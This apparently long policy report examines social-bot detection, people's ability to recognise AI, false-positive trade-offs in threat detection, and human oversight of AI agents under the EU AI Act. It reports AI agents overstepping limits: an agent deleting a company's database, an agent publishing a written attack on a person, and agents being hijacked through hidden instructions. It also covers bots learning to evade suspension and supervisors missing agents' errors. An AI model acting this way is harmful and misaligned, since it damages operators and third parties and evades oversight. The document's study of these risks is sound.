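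A later version of Botometer performed better, and politicians are not typical users, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well today's detectors work. The statistical problem remains because the share of a detector's alarms that are false rises as bots become rarer, even though its AUC stays the same.

### Tests on accounts run by language models

The bot-detection tool Botometer rated nearly all the accounts in an early group of bots that used ChatGPT as human. Yang and Menczer's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes the group's 1,140 Twitter accounts, which promoted cryptocurrency and three suspicious websites. The researchers found the accounts because ChatGPT refused some of the operator's requests and the bots posted the refusals, including the words "as an AI language model". The researchers could then see other signs, such as the shared websites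 and the dense network of accounts following one another.

Researchers disagree about what detectors should rely on now. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection in the era of large language models*, favours features that an operator cannot easily rewrite. A detector using account features such as age, followers and profile details reached an AUC of 0.977 on 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts, compared with 0.830 for one using only text. Combining the two added almost nothing. When Katyal altered the bots' posts to look more like human ones, the text detector got worse and the account detector was unaffected.

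This is a good argument against relying on text alone, but the test was probably too easy. The data are old, and 46 percent of the humans in the sample had Twitter's verification badge, which most people lack, compared with about 1 percent of the bots. Operators can also buy old accounts. Most accounts in the cryptocurrency network were more than seven years old, which would have made them look more human.

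Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, argue for analysing the text more closely. They collected 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages and had two AI models write replacements in the style of the original posters. On single messages, existing detectors had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.70, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A detector trained on the new examples reached 0.97.

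The detector's AUC for single posts fell to about 0.72 on the cryptocurrency bots, which it had not seen in training. Averaging the scores of all of an account's posts raised the AUC to as high as 0.99, and 20 posts were enough for about 0.97. A detector therefore has plenty of evidence about a bot that posts propaganda every day, but much less about a recruiter's agent that sends each stranger two short messages, unless the platform can compare all the messages the agent sends.

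Short messages were harder to recognise, as was text from the larger of the two AI models. The best detector scored 0.98 in English, 0.95 in Arabic and only 0.73 in Chinese. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that the cryptocurrency bots were an early and unusually careless effort, so newer bots may be much harder to catch. They advise against using their detector to ban accounts automatically.

Neither test settles the disagreement. The account detector was tested on a sample in which the humans were unusually easy to recognise, and the text detector's best result came from bots that had published their own refusals. A platform would benefit from using account data, text and signs of coordination together, because to avoid detection an operator would then need old accounts, convincing text and a way to keep the accounts from acting together.

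Some bots also change their behaviour to avoid detection. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, studied 80 bots on an experimental social network with 225 human accounts. The bots' software had learned by trial and error when to post, follow, like or stay quiet to gain influence without being suspended. Detectors trained on older data did badly. One of the better ones found 60 percent of the bots, but 44 percent of the accounts it flagged were human. Another labelled every account a bot and was right 51 percent of the time, because about half the accounts in that comparison were bots.

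Bots are far rarer than that on most platforms. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), many tests also make detectors look more accurate than they are by choosing the human accounts at random. A harder test would include people who post as often as bots do, and use accounts from a later year or another platform. Few people post 200 times a day, but detectors are most likely to mistake those people for bots.

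### Whether people can recognise an AI

People are not reliably better than automated systems at detecting bots. In Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), each participant exchanged text messages with a person and an AI model at the same time, then chose which was human. After five minutes, participants chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and 36 percent of the time when it had only basic instructions.

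Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version of the test with a newer model, GPT-5, which participants mistook for the human 59 percent of the time. Participants who knew more about language models or often used chatbots did no better than the rest. Each wrong answer was also a false positive, because the participant had taken a real person for a machine.

A test in Finnish produced a similar result, although the researchers had expected the language to help the judges. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found that 17 of 36 judges correctly picked the human over ChatGPT 5.2, 16 picked the AI and three were undecided. Many judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but the model could also write colloquially. Judgements based on language were wrong more often than right. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to expect less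 widely spoken languages to protect people.

People do better in some settings. In the group discussions described in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), they told humans from AI with 72 percent accuracy. Listeners in *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversation, were 73 percent accurate. AI doesn't pass as human everywhere, but even at 73 percent accuracy, people are wrong more than a quarter of the time.

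All these participants also knew they might be dealing with an AI. A lonely teenager who gets a friendly message has no such warning, and users of the Reddit forum in the Zurich experiment never publicly questioned whether the bots were human. It would be more useful to ask people to report behaviour they can recognise whether or not a program is behind it, such as an account praising an attack or pressing them to move to a private channel.

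### An invented example with a billion users

Detecting dangerous people is even harder because there are so few of them. In an example with invented figures, a company has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. It can choose between a sensitive detector, which catches 99 percent of these users and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, and a strict one, which catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 0.001 percent.

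| Invented example | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planners flagged | 990 | 600 |
| Planners missed | 10 | 400 |
| Harmless users flagged | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total flags | about 1,001,000 | about 10,600 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| Full-time reviewers needed | about 4,170 | about 44 |

The sensitive detector wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 harmless users, but users outnumber planners a million to one, so 999 of every 1,000 people it flags are harmless.

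If the company runs the detector every week and each flag takes ten minutes to check, the sensitive detector's flags would take about 167,000 hours a week to review. That would require about 4,170 people working 40 hours a week. The strict detector's flags would take about 1,770 hours a week and require about 44 people.

Now suppose the company chooses the strict detector, and its reviewers refer 80 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the false ones to the police. The police receive about 980 names, from 480 real cases and 500 false ones. Review has raised the share of real cases from 5.7 percent to 49 percent. But the reviewers have also dismissed 120 people who were planning violence, and they never saw the 400 the detector missed, so the police hear about fewer than half of the planners.

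With the sensitive detector, equally good reviewers would refer 792 planners and about 50,000 harmless people to the police. No police force could investigate that many people properly every week, so investigators would miss some of the planners.

Switching from the sensitive detector to the strict one spares about 990,000 harmless people from having a stranger read their conversations, but 390 more planners go undetected. Better reviewers cannot remove this trade-off, but a company can reduce it by using different thresholds for different responses. It could show a helpline number to many people with little harm, and call the police only in the strongest cases.

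The example assumes unusually accurate software. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's figures imply that Botometer wrongly flagged about 2.5 percent of humans, roughly 2,500 times the strict detector's rate. Detecting bots is a different task, but nothing suggests that judging violent intent is easier. Mistakes also accumulate, so a strict detector that flagged a different 10,000 harmless people each week would flag 520,000 in a year.

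### The figures that nobody has published

Outsiders cannot do this calculation for OpenAI because the company has published its number of police referrals but not its numbers of flags, dismissals and mistakes. Nobody, including OpenAI, knows how many users are planning violence.

European rules require platforms to report what proportion of moderation decisions they automate, indicators of how accurate the automated tools are, and how many moderators they employ, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. These figures cover moderation in general, so high accuracy in removing spam could hide low accuracy in recognising threats. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions human oversight of its automated systems, but the numbers are in separate spreadsheets.

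In November, OpenAI (2026) published a more detailed evaluation of a different detector, its classifier for images of child sexual abuse. It covers the classifier's precision in live use and its performance across demographic groups. A similar evaluation for threats of violence would be harder to produce, but knowing how often reviewers agreed with the software would still be useful.

False negatives are the hardest errors to count. In the invented example, the strict detector misses 400 people among almost a billion, so a company would have to check about 2.5 million unflagged users at random to find one of them. It could learn more by checking, after every attack or foiled plot, whether the attacker or plotter had an account, what they wrote there and whether the software flagged it. A yearly count of the hits and misses would give outsiders at least a rough idea of what share of dangerous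 users the system catches.

### How reliable human reviewers are

There appears to be little public evidence on how accurately AI companies' staff judge threats, so the 80 percent in the invented example could be too high or too low. The best available evidence comes from people doing other tasks.

In the experiment by La Gatta and colleagues, 86 active participants could report accounts they thought were bots. The researchers pooled the reports, giving more weight to people who had been right more often. This method identified 51 percent of the bots, and 67 percent of the accounts it flagged were bots. Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Participants did not improve over five days, perhaps because nobody told them whether their reports were right. Professional reviewers would face the same difficulty if they never learned what the police found.

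People and software also tended to catch different bots, which makes them useful to combine. Their classifications matched only about half the time, little more than expected by chance. La Gatta and colleagues trained the detectors on data from the experiment, then combined them with the human reports. In the most precise combination, 87 percent of the flagged accounts were bots, but it still missed about a third of the bots. A platform facing a new campaign would not have that training data at the start.

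Trained people can disagree even about how to apply categories they wrote themselves. When Segersven and Henttonen separately classified how their judges had tried to spot the AI, they disagreed on 39 percent of the items and had to discuss them. Assessing a threat is a different task, but it also requires fitting ambiguous text into a category.

A company therefore needs a rule for when reviewers disagree, and that rule can matter as much as the reviewers' skill. Suppose two people independently review every flag from the strict detector in the invented example. If both must agree before the company calls the police, it reports 384 planners and 25 harmless people. If one is enough, it reports 576 planners and 975 harmless people. Real reviewers would often make the same mistakes because they read the same ambiguous messages, so a second opinion would help less than these figures suggest.

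Review is also likely to be worse in languages that few of a company's reviewers speak well. In La Gatta and colleagues' English-language experiment, native English speakers averaged 0.52 at finding bots and other participants averaged 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of bots found. The gap may partly reflect knowledge of American politics, since the bots discussed subjects such as health insurance. Reviewers need that kind of local knowledge to tell a threat from a song lyric or a joke. In those languages, the company could therefore miss more dangerous people and accuse more innocent ones.

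Reviewing can also harm the reviewers. Moderators may spend their days looking at executions, child abuse and threats. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. A settlement does not prove every claim, but companies should take the risk seriously. Ten minutes per case may be a reasonable average, but it leaves out the breaks, counselling and other work that people who read violent conversations all day will need, so the 44 reviewers in the example are a minimum.

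### AI systems as first reviewers

Software already makes most moderation decisions on some platforms. In the second half of 2025, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8 percent of rule-breaking content without human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of these decisions, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2 percent for the first half of that year, when it removed about 27.8 million items in the EU. An error rate of 0.8 percent on those removals would mean about 222,000 mistakes.

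These figures show that software can handle a huge volume of ordinary violations, but not how much harmful content it missed. Most of what TikTok removes is probably much easier to judge than a private conversation about violence, and wrongly deleting a video is easier to correct than wrongly sending the police to someone.

Language models have a poor record at recognising other AI systems. The AI examiners in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* were right 47 percent of the time, and those in *Human or Machine?* averaged 45 percent, both well below the human participants. In La Gatta and colleagues' test, one language model found 95 percent of the bots only because it called almost everyone a bot. Another improved considerably after training on examples from the experiment. Language models are still attractive as first reviewers of possible threats because they can read a whole conversation.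 Judging whether a user is dangerous is a different task from recognising a bot, so a company would have to test a model on that task before trusting it.

The potential benefit of AI review is large. In the invented example, suppose an AI reviewer checks the sensitive detector's million flags, keeping 90 percent of the real cases and dismissing 99 percent of the false ones. Human reviewers would then receive about 10,900 cases, including 891 planners. That is roughly as many cases as they would get from the strict detector, but with 291 more planners. They would also avoid reading nearly a million harmless conversations.

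This works only if the AI reviewer can detect signs the detector missed. If both rely on the same violent words, the reviewer will repeat the detector's mistakes. The AI reviewer in the example would also dismiss 99 planners, whose conversations no person would read. Human reviewers should therefore regularly check a sample of what the AI dismisses. They should concentrate on the cases that were hardest for it to classify, because a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain no planners.

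## What human oversight of agents can and cannot prevent

A company's reviewers usually look at an account only after software has flagged it, and by then the user may already have done harm. Someone who oversees an AI agent can step in earlier by checking an action before the agent takes it. This helps catch mistakes by an honest operator's agent but does very little to stop a terrorist who deliberately uses an agent to do harm.

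The argument for requiring such oversight is roughly that agents can do serious harm, that a person watching would notice the harm and stop it, that this person has the time and power to do so, and that the drawbacks, mainly staff time and slower agents, are acceptable.

Agents can do serious harm. In April 2026 an agent powered by Claude deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds, according to news reports cited by UC Riverside (2026). Shayegani, who led research there on agents that operate desktop computers, found that they might keep trying to finish a task even when it was unsafe or contradictory. Whether human oversight can prevent such harm depends on who is watching and what they can see.

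### When the operator is the attacker

The argument for human oversight relies on the assumption that the overseer wants to prevent harm. In the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign, the attackers approved the agent's most important steps, so by that measure it was fairly well supervised. Their approvals did not protect the victims, and checking the agent's unreliable results probably made the attacks more effective.

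Oversight of malicious operators has to come from the provider, the platform or the state. A law could require these operators to approve every action their agents take, which would slow an attack if they complied, but a spy or a terrorist would switch the approvals off.

An honest operator's agent can malfunction, or an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in a web page or email it reads. The operator's supervision helps against both because the operator wants neither. Hijacking is the only case where this supervision could stop a terrorist. A group that took over a charity's agent to send propaganda would depend on the charity's staff not looking at the messages. There appears to be no documented case of terrorists doing this.

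Some operators are careless but not malicious. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun claimed to have meant no harm, but had told it to answer comments without asking first. If the software had required approval before publishing anything, the operator could have stopped the agent's written attack on Scott Shambaugh. The case for requiring approval therefore rests on accidents, carelessness and hijacking, and lawmakers should not present the requirement as a way to control terrorists' own agents.

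### Ways to supervise an agent

Under the strictest method of oversight, the agent must wait for a person's approval before each action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Monitoring is less strict, since the agent works without waiting while a person watches and can stop it. In batch review, a person checks related actions as a group. In AI-assisted review, another AI system reads everything and passes the doubtful cases to a person.

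Supervision can also begin before the agent starts working. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, monitored it and reviewed the results.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends matching the method of oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. An agent that renames files in a folder with a backup needs little supervision, whereas one that transfers money should stop and ask for approval. The Consensus would also let operators relax their supervision as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible for routine work, but a good record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of what an agent will do when somebody tries to hijack it.

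Reversibility matters because supervisors need time and the power to intervene, as well as good judgement. A primer on the Social Science Research Council's website, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and can control it before a small error becomes a serious one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that they must be able to withdraw the agent's access and restore a safe state. If the agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, supervisors can no longer stop or undo it.

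The agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds, barely enough time to read a warning, so nobody could have saved it by watching. An approval step might have prevented the deletion, and a backup the agent could not reach would have made it much less serious.

### An agent that writes to strangers

Suppose a museum wants photographs of a shipyard that closed in 1985. It asks an agent to find 600 people who worked there, or their children, and write to each of them. Six of the drafts contain a serious mistake, such as a cheerful message to the widow of a man who died in an accident at the yard. A staff member takes a minute to read a message, and the agent can send one every two seconds.

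| Method (invented figures) | Staff time | Likely result |
|---|---:|---|
| Approve every message | 10 hours | Staff catch most mistakes if they keep concentrating |
| Watch the agent and stop it if necessary | 20 minutes | If staff take a minute to react, about 30 more messages go out |
| Read 30 random drafts before the batch goes out | 30 minutes | 27 percent chance of finding at least one of the six mistakes |
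| Read 50 drafts that an AI reviewer flags | 50 minutes | Staff see only the mistakes the AI recognises |

Now suppose someone hijacks the agent, and the last 400 drafts all link to an extremist group's fundraising page. A random sample of 30 would almost certainly include at least one of them. Reading a sample is therefore likely to catch a problem that repeats but likely to miss a single bad message.

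A simple rule could block every link except those to the museum's website, so staff should not have to look for the link themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend automatic checks for anything that does not require judgement. This leaves people more time for what does, such as the letter to the widow. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that supervision also lets people contribute their own knowledge. For example, someone who grew up near the yard might recognise the widow's name.

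The museum would do best to combine methods. Staff could agree on a plan with the agent, block outside links, and read the first 20 drafts along with the 50 the AI flagged. This would take little more than an hour. They should do it before anything goes out, because the museum could only apologise to the widow for a message it had already sent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties among the irreversible actions for which later review may not be enough. It also suggests letting an agent continue with unrelated work while one action awaits approval, so the museum's agent could keep looking for former workers while staff read the drafts.

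Slower sending would also help. At 20 messages an hour, the job would take 30 hours, but if staff needed a minute to stop the agent, at most one more message would go out in that time.

If the operator is a recruiter for a violent group, most of these precautions only improve the recruiter's messages. The people who receive the messages have no part in supervising the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls this problem "third-party opacity", meaning that people affected by an agent they do not use cannot identify, challenge or correct what it did.

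A sending limit would still help, but only if the platform imposed it. At 20 messages an hour, one account would take about seven months to contact 100,000 people. The recruiter could open more accounts, so the limit's effectiveness would depend on how well the platform could link them.

### What supervisors miss

Researchers have begun to test whether people notice when an agent goes wrong. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites to compare four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in how people and agents divided the work and how closely the people were involved.

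Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not similarly improve people's chances of stopping a problematic action once it had started. No strategy was best on every measure of participants' opinions. Participants' comments suggested that they needed to recognise when a decision was needed, as well as have the means to intervene.

The study suggests that a supervisor does more good by preventing a bad action than by trying to catch it, but with only 48 participants and four strategies, it cannot settle which strategy is best. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes, however, that someone who approves a plan in outline cannot catch an error in the details of a later step. The museum's staff could approve "write to former workers' families" without realising whom that included.

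People can also check an agent's work diligently and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code, some of it containing defects that caused no visible error. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed these defects. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A company therefore cannot treat supervisors' confidence or the number of checks they run as proof that its oversight works.

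People supervise agents less consistently in practice than in experiments. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) paid more or less attention depending on the task's risk and complexity, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Several often skipped the agent's explanation of its reasoning because it was too long or took too much effort to read. One had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. A hijacked agent may do its damage during a task that looks routine, when people reasonably spend less time checking.

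Most of this research is about people who write software, so the results may not carry over exactly to other work. A museum employee may find it easier to judge a letter than a programmer does to judge code, but is less likely to know how an agent can go wrong.

### Whether oversight wears people out

Supervisors may get worse at the job the longer they do it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with agents. People who approve one harmless request after another stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. People who leave their work to an agent also gradually lose the skills they need to judge it.

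Automation bias, the habit of deferring to software, makes this worse. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on approvals as evidence of good work, tired supervisors will teach the agents to write confident plans that are easy to skim. People will then approve those plans even more readily.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives its user a page to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions while its user tries to keep up. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that people cannot learn. According to the Singapore Consensus, Anthropic found that experienced users let agents do more without approval but also interrupted them more often. Some users may be learning when to pay attention.

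Mitchell and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment. Much of their evidence comes from older automation, studies of chatbots and users' own accounts. This evidence is enough to justify precautions, but it does not establish how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills, or whether all of them do.

The precautions they propose include breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and regular practice without AI. A company can also plant known errors to see whether supervisors catch them. The museum's manager could slip a letter with the wrong name into the batch and give the reader a break if it went unnoticed. This would test the supervision directly, but staff might resent it, and managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

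Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's work should approve it. A terrorist's approval is worthless because of this conflict of interest, and ordinary employees can have a milder form of it. An employee with a target of 600 letters a day has a motive to approve them quickly, even without wishing anyone harm.

### When officials rely on software

Moving oversight from the operator to a provider or the police does not avoid automation bias, because their staff also rely on software to decide where to look. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some left the final decision to a person's discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded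 that the vast majority of the evidence showed people could not reliably do what these policies expected.

Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overruling software that recommended releasing a defendant. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the software's reasoning did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persisted even when people had been trained and explicitly told to check the system.

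Some of the evidence Green cites is positive. An evaluation of child welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff were able to override many of the software's errors. Some people in some jobs can therefore oversee software well, but an agency would have to test whether its own staff can.

Green also argues that oversight policies create a false sense of security. An agency can defend unreliable software by pointing out that an officer checks every result, and then blame the officer when something goes wrong. This is a particular danger in counterterrorism, where almost everyone the software flags may be innocent and an officer may fear dismissing a real attacker.

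Green would require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Security agencies would object to publishing details that might help terrorists avoid detection. An independent body with access to secret material could examine those details instead, and the agency could still publish its error rates.

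Later research on agents mostly supports Green's doubts about whether people can catch errors. Agents may be harder to oversee than the software he studied, because that software usually gave officials one recommendation to judge, while an agent may take dozens of steps. But Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that good design can leave supervisors fewer errors to catch.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

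The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as education and the courts, and safety components of some regulated products. In its current text, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use the systems may have to carry out some of the oversight measures themselves.

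Under the Act, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, but the evidence Green collected suggests that awareness alone will not prevent it.

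When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it. EU or national law can exempt policing, border control, migration and asylum where it considers this requirement disproportionate. The exemption could cover many of the agencies most likely to use such a system to look for terrorists, although the London and Detroit cases show why a second check may be needed.

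Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the amended timetable on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. Systems on the market before then generally must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

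Even then, Article 14 will do little about a terrorist's agent. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A general-purpose agent that writes to strangers would probably fall outside Article 14, whether a museum or a terrorist recruiter used it. Even if Article 14 did cover the recruiter's agent, the recruiter would be the person with the power to stop it.

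Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This could help if, for example, an employee might abuse an honest organisation's system, but not if the whole organisation had a violent purpose, because the organisation would choose the overseers.

The EU's rules for the companies that supply the underlying models are more relevant to terrorism. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains relatively little about malicious misuse, but that the code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures to prevent it. The code is voluntary, but it puts the responsibility on a company that can refuse a terrorist's request, instead of relying on the terrorist to supervise the agent.

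Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits systems designed to work largely without people. One of their examples shows why adding an AI supervisor may not be enough. Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, and it lost money. The company tried again with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive. The business did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.
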